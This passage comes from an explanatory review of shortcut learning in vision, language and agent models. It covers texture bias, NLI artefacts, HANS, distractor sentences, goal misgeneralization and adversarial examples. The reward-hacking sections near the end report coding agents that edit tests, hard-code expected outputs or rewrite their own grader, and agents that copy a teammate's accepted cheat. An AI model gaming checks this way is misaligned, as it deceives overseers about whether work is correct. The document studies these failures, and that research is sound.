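Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the networks' preference for texture came from their design or from the training images. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the category. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels scored 70.0 per cent on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0 per cent when trained and tested on the stylised version, which shows that small patches were no longer enough to classify the images. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when trained on ordinary ImageNet. Since the architecture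 was the same, the researchers concluded that the texture bias came from the data.

The network trained only on stylised images was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, putting the right category first 60.2 per cent of the time, against 76.1 per cent for the standard network. Texture helps identify objects, so a network that neglects it loses some accuracy. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones gave 76.7 per cent.

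The stylised-only network coped better than the standard one with most of the distortions that the researchers applied themselves, such as noise and low contrast. On a separate benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, however, it made slightly more errors (a score of 77.3 against 76.7, where lower is better), so a stronger shape bias was evidently not enough to make a network more robust. Training on both stylised and standard images brought the score down to 69.3.

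### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the usual reading of the elephant-skinned cat. They object to the test on three grounds. The "texture" component of an image often includes colours and pieces of outline. It also covers the whole picture, including the background, so a network that adds up local evidence gets more for the texture category than for the shape category. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

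The original study lends some support to the first two. Geirhos and colleagues made their bottle texture from photographs of many bottles side by side, and they acknowledged that textures as they defined them could contain local shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more images from the test in which the texture contains shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also ran a control in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette and the background was white. The networks' texture bias was weaker there, as expected if the textured backgrounds had added to it, but the researchers considered these images harder to interpret.

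Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time and measured the remaining accuracy, rather than making cues compete. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 images from 16 categories. The people chose from written category names rather than icons, and could answer "not clear".

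The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network. CLIP learned by matching images with their captions. The version here uses a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
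| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy on images with reduced texture but little more than a quarter after the finer shuffle. A network that recognised objects mainly by repeating surface patterns should have lost little accuracy after the shuffle, since elephant skin looks much the same when its pieces are rearranged. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Several newer models had much less of this weakness, and CLIP came close to the human results, but EfficientNet was as fragile as the basic ResNet-50, so newer designs and training methods do not always help.

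The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it appears in the table. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape, so part of the difference between 80 and 28 per cent may come from the shuffle being the stronger treatment. The choice of images also matters, because most of the 800 were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62 per cent of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24 per cent after the shuffle. Local shape still mattered more in 88 per cent of the categories, but the 38 per cent loss of accuracy with reduced texture suggests that texture matters too.

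Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To check their effect, the researchers drew the edges of an 8 × 8 grid onto unshuffled images. The basic ResNet-50 fell to 54 per cent with the edges alone and to 7 per cent with real shuffling, so the edges explain only some of the damage. The ResNet-50 with modern training fell to 55 and 34 per cent, so the edges caused most of its decline. Modern training methods often blank out or paste in rectangular pieces of images, and Burgert and colleagues concede that this may have helped the newer models in the shuffle test.

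The two methods also measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that images with conflicting cues show which cue determines the answer when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. People in the 2018 experiment nearly always chose shape, yet those in the 2025 experiment lost only 3.5 per cent of their accuracy when the pieces of an object were out of order in the 3 × 3 grid. Likewise, a network that classifies images with conflicting cues by texture may still represent shape in its intermediate layers.

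Standard networks trained on ImageNet do call many of these cats elephants, and people don't. The 2020 paper's example therefore still supports the general point that a network may combine features in a way its designers did not intend. But newer evidence undermines the paper's explanation that deep networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore global shape. "Local structure" would be a safer description than "texture", and it also fits the BagNet result, since a patch of 33 × 33 pixels can contain an eye or a beak as well as fur.

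The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest about whether convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. Burgert and colleagues argue that they are not, but the 2018 study had already attributed the bias to the training data. The later results show that the training method also matters. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern method kept 62 per cent of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, rather than 28 per cent.

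Burgert and colleagues found different patterns outside everyday photographs when they trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite collections. The satellite models depended more on texture than those for photographs or medical images, and most of the medical models lost a lot of accuracy without colour. Relying on these features is not necessarily a shortcut. A field or a housing estate seen from above is largely a texture, so a designer may well want a satellite model to use it. Colour is a legitimate sign of disease in many images of skin and tissue, but it could also be used to identify the laboratory that prepared a slide, much as the X-rays could be traced to their hospital, and removing all colour does not show which of these a model relied on.

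## Cue words and word overlap in language benchmarks

Geirhos and colleagues discuss language only briefly. Their main example is the language model BERT, which could do better than chance at choosing the right line of argument by detecting the word "not". They also cite work on annotation artefacts, which are patterns in a dataset that come from how people write its examples. These studies, along with two tests of word overlap, became standard examples in later surveys of language models.

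### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

Paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the large NLI datasets. For the Stanford corpus, SNLI, each worker read a photograph's caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. MultiNLI used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier using only the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypotheses. It reached 67.0 per cent accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3 per cent. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9 and 52.3 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the most common label.

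The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a true sentence quickly, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or detail that the caption didn't specify. For a false one, they often used a negation or wrote that the people were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of entailment described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words that most strongly indicated entailment.

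Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. They looked for give-away words using the conditional probability

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of hypotheses containing the word w that have the label l. For "Nobody" and contradiction in SNLI it was 1.00, from 52 hypotheses. A model that saw only hypotheses beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The largest relative gains came on SNLI (69.0 against 34.3 per cent) and MultiNLI (55.5 against 35.5), the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses. On SICK, where rules generated the sentences and people only judged them, there was no gain at all.

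Such patterns can come from automatic word replacement as well as from human writing. In FrameNet+, another of the datasets, this method produced hypotheses such as "That is the road the system works". Ungrammatical hypotheses were often labelled "not entailed", and the hypothesis-only model seems to have used this.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains a shortcut opportunity, but a model that sees both sentences may not use it. To check, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three standard NLI models scored 93.4 per cent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is evidence of some reliance, but a model that followed exactly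 the same cues as the classifier would have got every hard example wrong. This model must therefore have made considerable use of the premise.

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) instead trained models on complete MultiNLI pairs and removed the premise only at test time. BERT's accuracy fell to 35.5 per cent, the level of always choosing the most common label. The paper takes this as a sign that BERT did not exploit the artefacts. Another possible explanation is that BERT gave nearly all these inputs the same label because inputs without a premise are unlike anything in its training data.

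### Arguments and the word "not"

Geirhos and colleagues emphasise a case from the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT). Each example has a claim, a reason, and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. If they all did, the same reason would support the opposite claim.

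The dataset's makers believed it was resistant to shortcuts. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that their neural models did no better than guessing when the training set also included each argument with the opposite claim. It concludes that looking at words or phrases is not enough to solve the task.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on the task 20 times. The best run scored 77 per cent, three points below the average for people without training, and the median run scored 71.2 per cent. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the world knowledge the task requires, so they looked for cues in the two warrants BERT had to choose between. In 64 per cent of all examples, "not" appeared in only one warrant, and choosing that warrant was correct in 61 per cent of those examples.

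On the test set alone, however, the "not" rule applied to 77 per cent of examples and was right in only 52 per cent of those. A model that followed the rule where it applied and guessed on the rest would be right between 51 and 52 per cent of the time. The 2020 paper is therefore right that "not" was enough to beat chance, but the word accounts for little of BERT's 77 per cent accuracy. Niven and Kao also found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are". On the examples that were easy for BERT, it relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

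They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still scored 71 per cent. Separately, adding the reason raised the score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. Added to the 71, these gains give the full 77, and Niven and Kao concluded that spurious cues explained the whole result. The arithmetic is weak evidence, because it combines the best runs of separate experiments.

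Their balanced test is much more convincing. They added a copy of every example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each pair of warrants appeared once with each answer. Any rule that uses only the warrants gets exactly half of these examples right. BERT, trained without the negated claims, averaged 50.4 per cent, and its best run scored 53.3. If it had understood even a moderate share of the arguments, it should have scored clearly above half. However, the training set had only 1,210 arguments, so the result shows what BERT learned from this dataset, not how much it could learn about arguments.

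### Word overlap and HANS

A shortcut can also depend on how the premise and hypothesis relate, which a hypothesis-only test would miss. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test three versions of this rule. For each version, the table gives a sentence pair for which the rule wrongly predicts entailment, and shows how many MultiNLI training examples support the rule and how many contradict it.

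| Heuristic: the premise entails… | Premise | Hypothesis | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent: any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

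Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. Even the 261 examples that contradict the broadest heuristic may do little to keep a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could still rely on word overlap and make an exception for negation.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it does not, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, because otherwise a model could reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" without comparing it with the premise. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each construction the test required.

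They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84 per cent on the usual test. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When it was not, they mostly scored below 10 per cent, where guessing would give 50. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Scores this far below chance show that the models were following a rule that gives the wrong answer on these pairs, rather than guessing.

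People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent accuracy, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75 and 77 per cent), so the heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data for BERT's failure, and most of their models did very well on HANS after training on similar examples. Other tests had already shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so the failure did not come from a general inability to represent grammar. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that chance also matters, since copies of BERT with similar MultiNLI scores varied widely on HANS.

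An average score can hide the problem, as it did with Waterbirds. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 84.6 per cent on MultiNLI and 52.4 per cent on HANS as a whole, which looks like guessing. On the non-entailed HANS pairs with lexical overlap, it scored only 9.5 per cent.

### Distractor sentences

Models can also use word overlap as a shortcut in question answering, because the sentence with the answer usually shares words with the question. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested for this on SQuAD by appending to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

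They built the sentences in four steps:

1. A program changed key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
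4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and rejected sentences that were ungrammatical or contradicted the real answer.

Answers received an F1 score, which gives partial credit when only some words match the correct answer. Across 16 published models, the average fell from 75.4 to 36.4 per cent when the test used whichever of up to five approved sentences lowered each model's score the most, and to about 47 per cent when it used one approved sentence chosen at random. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 per cent in the random version.

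The wrong answers suggest that the models were matching words. Jia and Liang examined four of the models in detail. When the added sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model took its new answer from that sentence in 96.6 per cent of cases. The models were also more likely to keep answering correctly when the passage repeated an exact phrase from the question.

Jia and Liang contrast this with the best-known attacks on image classifiers, in which a change too small for people to see alters the network's answer. The reading models have the opposite fault, which Jia and Liang call overstability. They miss changes that alter the meaning, and so treat a sentence about NBC as if it answered a question about ABC. The network that labelled abstract patterns "guitar" made a similar error. It responded to familiar parts of a guitar when no guitar was there, as the reading models respond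 to familiar words when the sentence doesn't contain the answer.

When Jia and Liang trained one model on passages with distractor sentences, its score on the distractor test rose from 34.8 to 70.4 per cent. They then moved the distractor to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, and the score dropped to 39.2 per cent. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers, replacing one shortcut with another.

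### How cue words differ from hospital marks

Shortcuts in vision and language have the same basic structure, but the cues often have different origins. Cows stand on grass in nature, while the link between the word "nobody" and contradiction mostly comes from how people did a writing task.

Language models also produce artefacts when they write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. BERT could then predict the labels from the hypotheses alone with 86 to 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for hypotheses written by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. These 2023 models produced stronger artefacts than crowd workers did, at least without filtering.

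A cue word also differs from the metal token on an X-ray because it is part of the meaning. The token has nothing to do with pneumonia, but the "nobody" in "Nobody is in a pool" makes the sentence contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis in its data containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. If nearly all the premises describe people doing things, "nobody" is good evidence for that label, but using it without checking the premise is a mistake.

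Word overlap is informative too. In SNLI, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of non-entailed hypotheses. Cue words are more like the texture of an elephant's skin in a photograph than the hospital's metal token in an X-ray, because a good model should give them some weight.

Cue words are hard to remove because they also carry meaning. Deleting "not" changes what a sentence means, whereas covering a hospital's token on an X-ray doesn't change how the patient's lungs look. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting whole examples can create a new cue. If a dataset loses all its contradictions containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead, which Niven and Kao later did for the warrants in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task.

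It can be unclear whether a correct guess is a shortcut. One dataset in the study by Poliak and colleagues includes the hypotheses "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and their model judged both correctly without access to the premise. It had learned something true about experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of bias, one that is not strictly wrong but makes the examples a poor test of inference.

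### Newer models

Larger models have overcome much of the original weakness. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning or solved examples. On the non-entailed HANS pairs, it scored 100 per cent for lexical overlap, 73.5 for subsequences and 80.0 for constituents. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, examined 40 MultiNLI errors by Llama 3.1 405B and found some ambiguity about the right label in every one. Small models can still fail. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3 per cent on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), though such a small model is a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

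Two studies tested whether models follow the form of a sentence or argument when it conflicts with what is plausible. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) had 14 models judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. Six scored above 95 per cent, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6. Some of the weaker models seemed to rely more on whether the conclusion was believable. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used sentences with nested clauses. Without step-by-step reasoning, the median gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. Strong results on one kind of structure therefore did not fully carry over to the other.

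Smaller open models still make errors with negation, though now because "not" has too little effect. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six of these models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right answer in 45 to 58 per cent of negated prompts, compared with more than 90 per cent of the positive versions. Adding the negation nearly always shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but usually not far enough. When the researchers disabled parts of the later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64 to 69 per cent. The models had therefore processed the negation, but a simpler association had then overridden it.

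Distractors are still a problem, now at a larger scale, because models often work from long collections of retrieved documents. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added irrelevant or misleading material to 11 datasets and found performance drops of up to 80 per cent in then state-of-the-art models. Longer reasoning made the results worse. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that the first tenth of the hard distractors often caused much of the loss. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) attributes similar drops to a reliance on word overlap and memorised facts, but its comparison shows only that misleading passages lower accuracy, not which of these causes is responsible.

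Dataset makers still use hypothesis-only tests, though not always in a form that can detect artefacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about South-East Asian cultures, reports that Gemma 3 27B's F1 score fell from about 87 to 24 when it received only the hypotheses, and concludes that the data are robust to simple artefacts. But the 2018 classifiers learned that "nobody" meant contradiction by training on thousands of labelled hypotheses. A model that has not trained on a dataset's hypotheses has not had the chance to learn its give-away words, so a low score does not show that there are none.

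## Game-playing agents, hiring tools and adversarial examples

The models in the earlier examples all chose a label or an answer for a given input. Geirhos and colleagues also apply their account to agents that choose a series of actions, to a tool for rating job applicants, and to images that an attacker has altered. A case fits the account exactly only if it has an intended solution, a regularity in the data that allows an unintended rule, and an out-of-distribution test on which the rule and the solution give different results.

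| Case | Regularity | Intended solution | Where the two come apart | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game agent that runs past a coin | The coin is always at the end of the level | Get the coin | Levels with the coin elsewhere | Exact |
| Robot trained in a simulator | Details that never vary in the simulator | The skill itself | The real world | Exact for some failures |
| Tetris program that pauses | Certain numbers in memory rise during good play | Play well | The same game | Loose |
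| Coding agent that games a test | Code that passes the tests is usually correct | Correct code | A task with a faulty test | Partial |
| Hiring tool | Most past applicants were men | Find good candidates | No test reported | Loose |
| Adversarial images | Faint patterns go with each category | Recognise the visible object | Images with altered patterns | Close for some attacks |

### Running past the coin

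Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, chooses actions. A reward function scores the results, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In the training levels it was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The experiment is similar to the stars-and-moons one, except that the agent chose actions rather than labels.

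The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so it did not ignore the coin entirely. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A similar agent, trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, was harder to correct. It still relied on location when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

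An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that loses its skills. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to follow a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far below a random policy, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

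### Leaving the simulator

Robot policies trained in simulation often fail on real robots. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the policies have adapted to details of the simulation, and note that varying the colours, sizes, textures and lighting in training helps a lot. For example, a policy that finds cups by a shade of red shared by every simulated cup could miss a real cup of a different colour.

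If a simulator gets friction wrong, even a policy that learned exactly what its designers wanted will push too hard or too softly on the real robot. This failure is not a shortcut, because no rule learned from the simulator's physics would have been right.

### Loopholes in the reward

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. The program was not a neural network. It used a short recording of a person playing to find numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise, then searched for button presses that made them rise further, so it did not learn to pause in the usual sense. It stacked the pieces badly, completed no lines, and paused just before the next piece would have ended the game.

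Shah and colleagues distinguish CoinRun from reward hacking, in which the reward is wrong because it is high for behaviour the designers do not want. Every reward in CoinRun was correct, but the rewards were consistent with more than one goal.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that brings the two closer together. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy that the designers actually use, and J(π, R) the average true reward that a policy π earns, with later rewards counting for less. The definition compares π with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when

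corr(R̃, R) > 0 under the base policy, but J(π, R) < J(π_base, R) after training on R̃.

In their traffic simulation, the proxy was the vehicles' average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Higher speeds went with shorter commutes when the policy's cars drove much as people do. Training on speed alone ended this correlation and made commutes longer than under the base policy.

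By this definition, reward hacking involves a shift in distribution, but the policy causes the shift by seeking out situations that were rare before. The policy meets those situations and earns reward in them during training, whereas the CoinRun agent never saw a misplaced coin until the test.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked this process in language models learning to write code. The models could rewrite the program that graded them. Their first attempts failed because they wrote test cases that their own solutions could not pass. They went back to solving the problems, but when this earned too little reward, they returned to rewriting the grader and succeeded. All of this happened on the training tasks.

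### Coding agents and faulty tests

Language model researchers have adopted the term "shortcut". Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define reward hacking as raising a proxy reward by exploiting shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. The term also appears in studies that examine finished models without training them.

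In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written description. In one version, a single expected value was wrong, so every correct program failed. The models were instructed to follow the description, so any pass counted as cheating. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76 per cent of tasks based on repairs to real software, but on only 2.9 per cent of a set of shorter problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that checked for the tested input and returned the expected value.

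Passing the tests and writing correct code usually go together, but the faulty test makes them conflict, just as a photograph of a cow on a beach separates the cow from its usual background. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, as expected if cheating depends on access to the cue, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks.

On problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate varied between 1 and 92 per cent depending on the wording of the prompt. A fixed rule of making the tests pass would have led to cheating whatever the prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. The study's 17 experiments used the one-wrong-value tasks, and the instructions always forbade special treatment of test inputs. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

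Seven per cent of Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too. That comparison overstates the effect of the example, because agents in teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that instruction, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

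Vaid considers two explanations, that the word "accepted" may act as permission and that the teammate's code shows a method that works. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports the first explanation, but most agents still copied the cheat, which supports the second. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a shortcut learned in training cannot by itself explain why the rate changed so much. The shortcut account helps identify where cheating is possible but is little help in predicting when it will happen.

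Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, report a case that fits better. They used reinforcement learning to train agents that could see a running measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The trained policy pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task left out of training. The display is the cue, and the new kinds of task are the out-of-distribution test.

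### Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014 Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with it. The programs learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They gave lower ratings to résumés with the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and to graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed".

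Geirhos and colleagues write that removing applicants' names would not have helped because the model always found a way around this. Dastin's report, which does not mention removing names, makes a weaker claim. It says Amazon edited the programs to treat particular terms neutrally, but its sources said this did not rule out other forms of discrimination.

It is also unclear whether the tool did well on data like its training data, which is one of the two conditions for calling a rule a shortcut. According to Dastin's sources, it often recommended unqualified people and gave results "almost at random". Amazon shut the project down and said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

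Even if the hiring tool had been more accurate, it might not have fitted the account of shortcut learning. If the company had judged men and women equally but had few female applicants, the word "women's" would be an accidental cue, and a test on a balanced group of applicants could expose it. But if past recruiters had favoured men, the word would help to predict their decisions on any new sample, and the mistake would be using those decisions as labels. It is unclear from Dastin's report which was the case. Geirhos and colleagues link only some problems of algorithmic fairness to shortcuts.

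### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Geirhos and colleagues consider vulnerability to these inputs one of the most severe failures of neural networks, and attribute it "at least partly" to shortcut learning. The main evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

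They treat a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using it all the same.

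To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could help. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took a picture, say of a dog, and chose a category at random, say "cat".
2. They changed the pixels very slightly until a standard network classified the picture as a cat.
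3. They labelled the picture "cat", though people would still see a dog.
4. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The new network got 63.3 per cent of the ordinary pictures right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original data. The visible animals in the altered set had almost no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the tiny changes. What it learned also worked on unaltered pictures, so similar faint patterns must occur in them naturally.

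In a stricter version, each category always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on the visible animal would mislabel the ordinary test pictures, but the new network still labelled 43.7 per cent of them correctly.

These features differ from the hospital marks on X-rays because they keep working on new, unaltered pictures from the same source and fail when an attacker reverses them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, for a network, a tail or an ear is no more natural than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Using the faint patterns is a fault only if the designers wanted the network to rely on what people can see, which they usually do.

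The explanation does not cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features the explanation relies on are as useful as natural ones. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

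### Whether the common name explains anything

A misplaced coin, a badly designed reward, a biased hiring record and an invisible pattern have little in common as causes of failure. If "shortcut" covers them all, it may mean only that a system did something its makers did not want, and calling the failures shortcuts would not explain them. Shah and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their own concept, which cannot be used to predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one.

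Where the definition fits, however, the grouping can be used to predict what will help. If a model fails because two rules agreed throughout its training data, adding examples on which they disagree should improve it, even with the same architecture and training method. Adding such examples helped in CoinRun, and roboticists see the same effect when they vary their simulators. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the unwanted cue instead. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used, and a network given ordinary training on these pictures was much harder to fool.

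The account also implies that models trained separately on similar data should share weaknesses, and adversarial examples made for one network do often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures that had been altered to fool a ResNet-50 and given the fixed wrong labels. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

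Neither prediction helps with a faulty reward. When Wu and Tang's models rewrote the grader, they earned reward on the training distribution while failing at the real task, without any distribution shift. More varied problems would not remove the incentive if the models could rewrite the grader for all of them, and an o.o.d. test that relied on the same grader would not reveal the fault. Finding the fault requires an independent check of the work, and correcting it requires changing the reward or the agent's access to the grader. Wu and Tang changed the training signal by giving less credit to attempts during which the model's internal activity matched a pattern associated with shortcuts.

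## Why networks learn the easier rule

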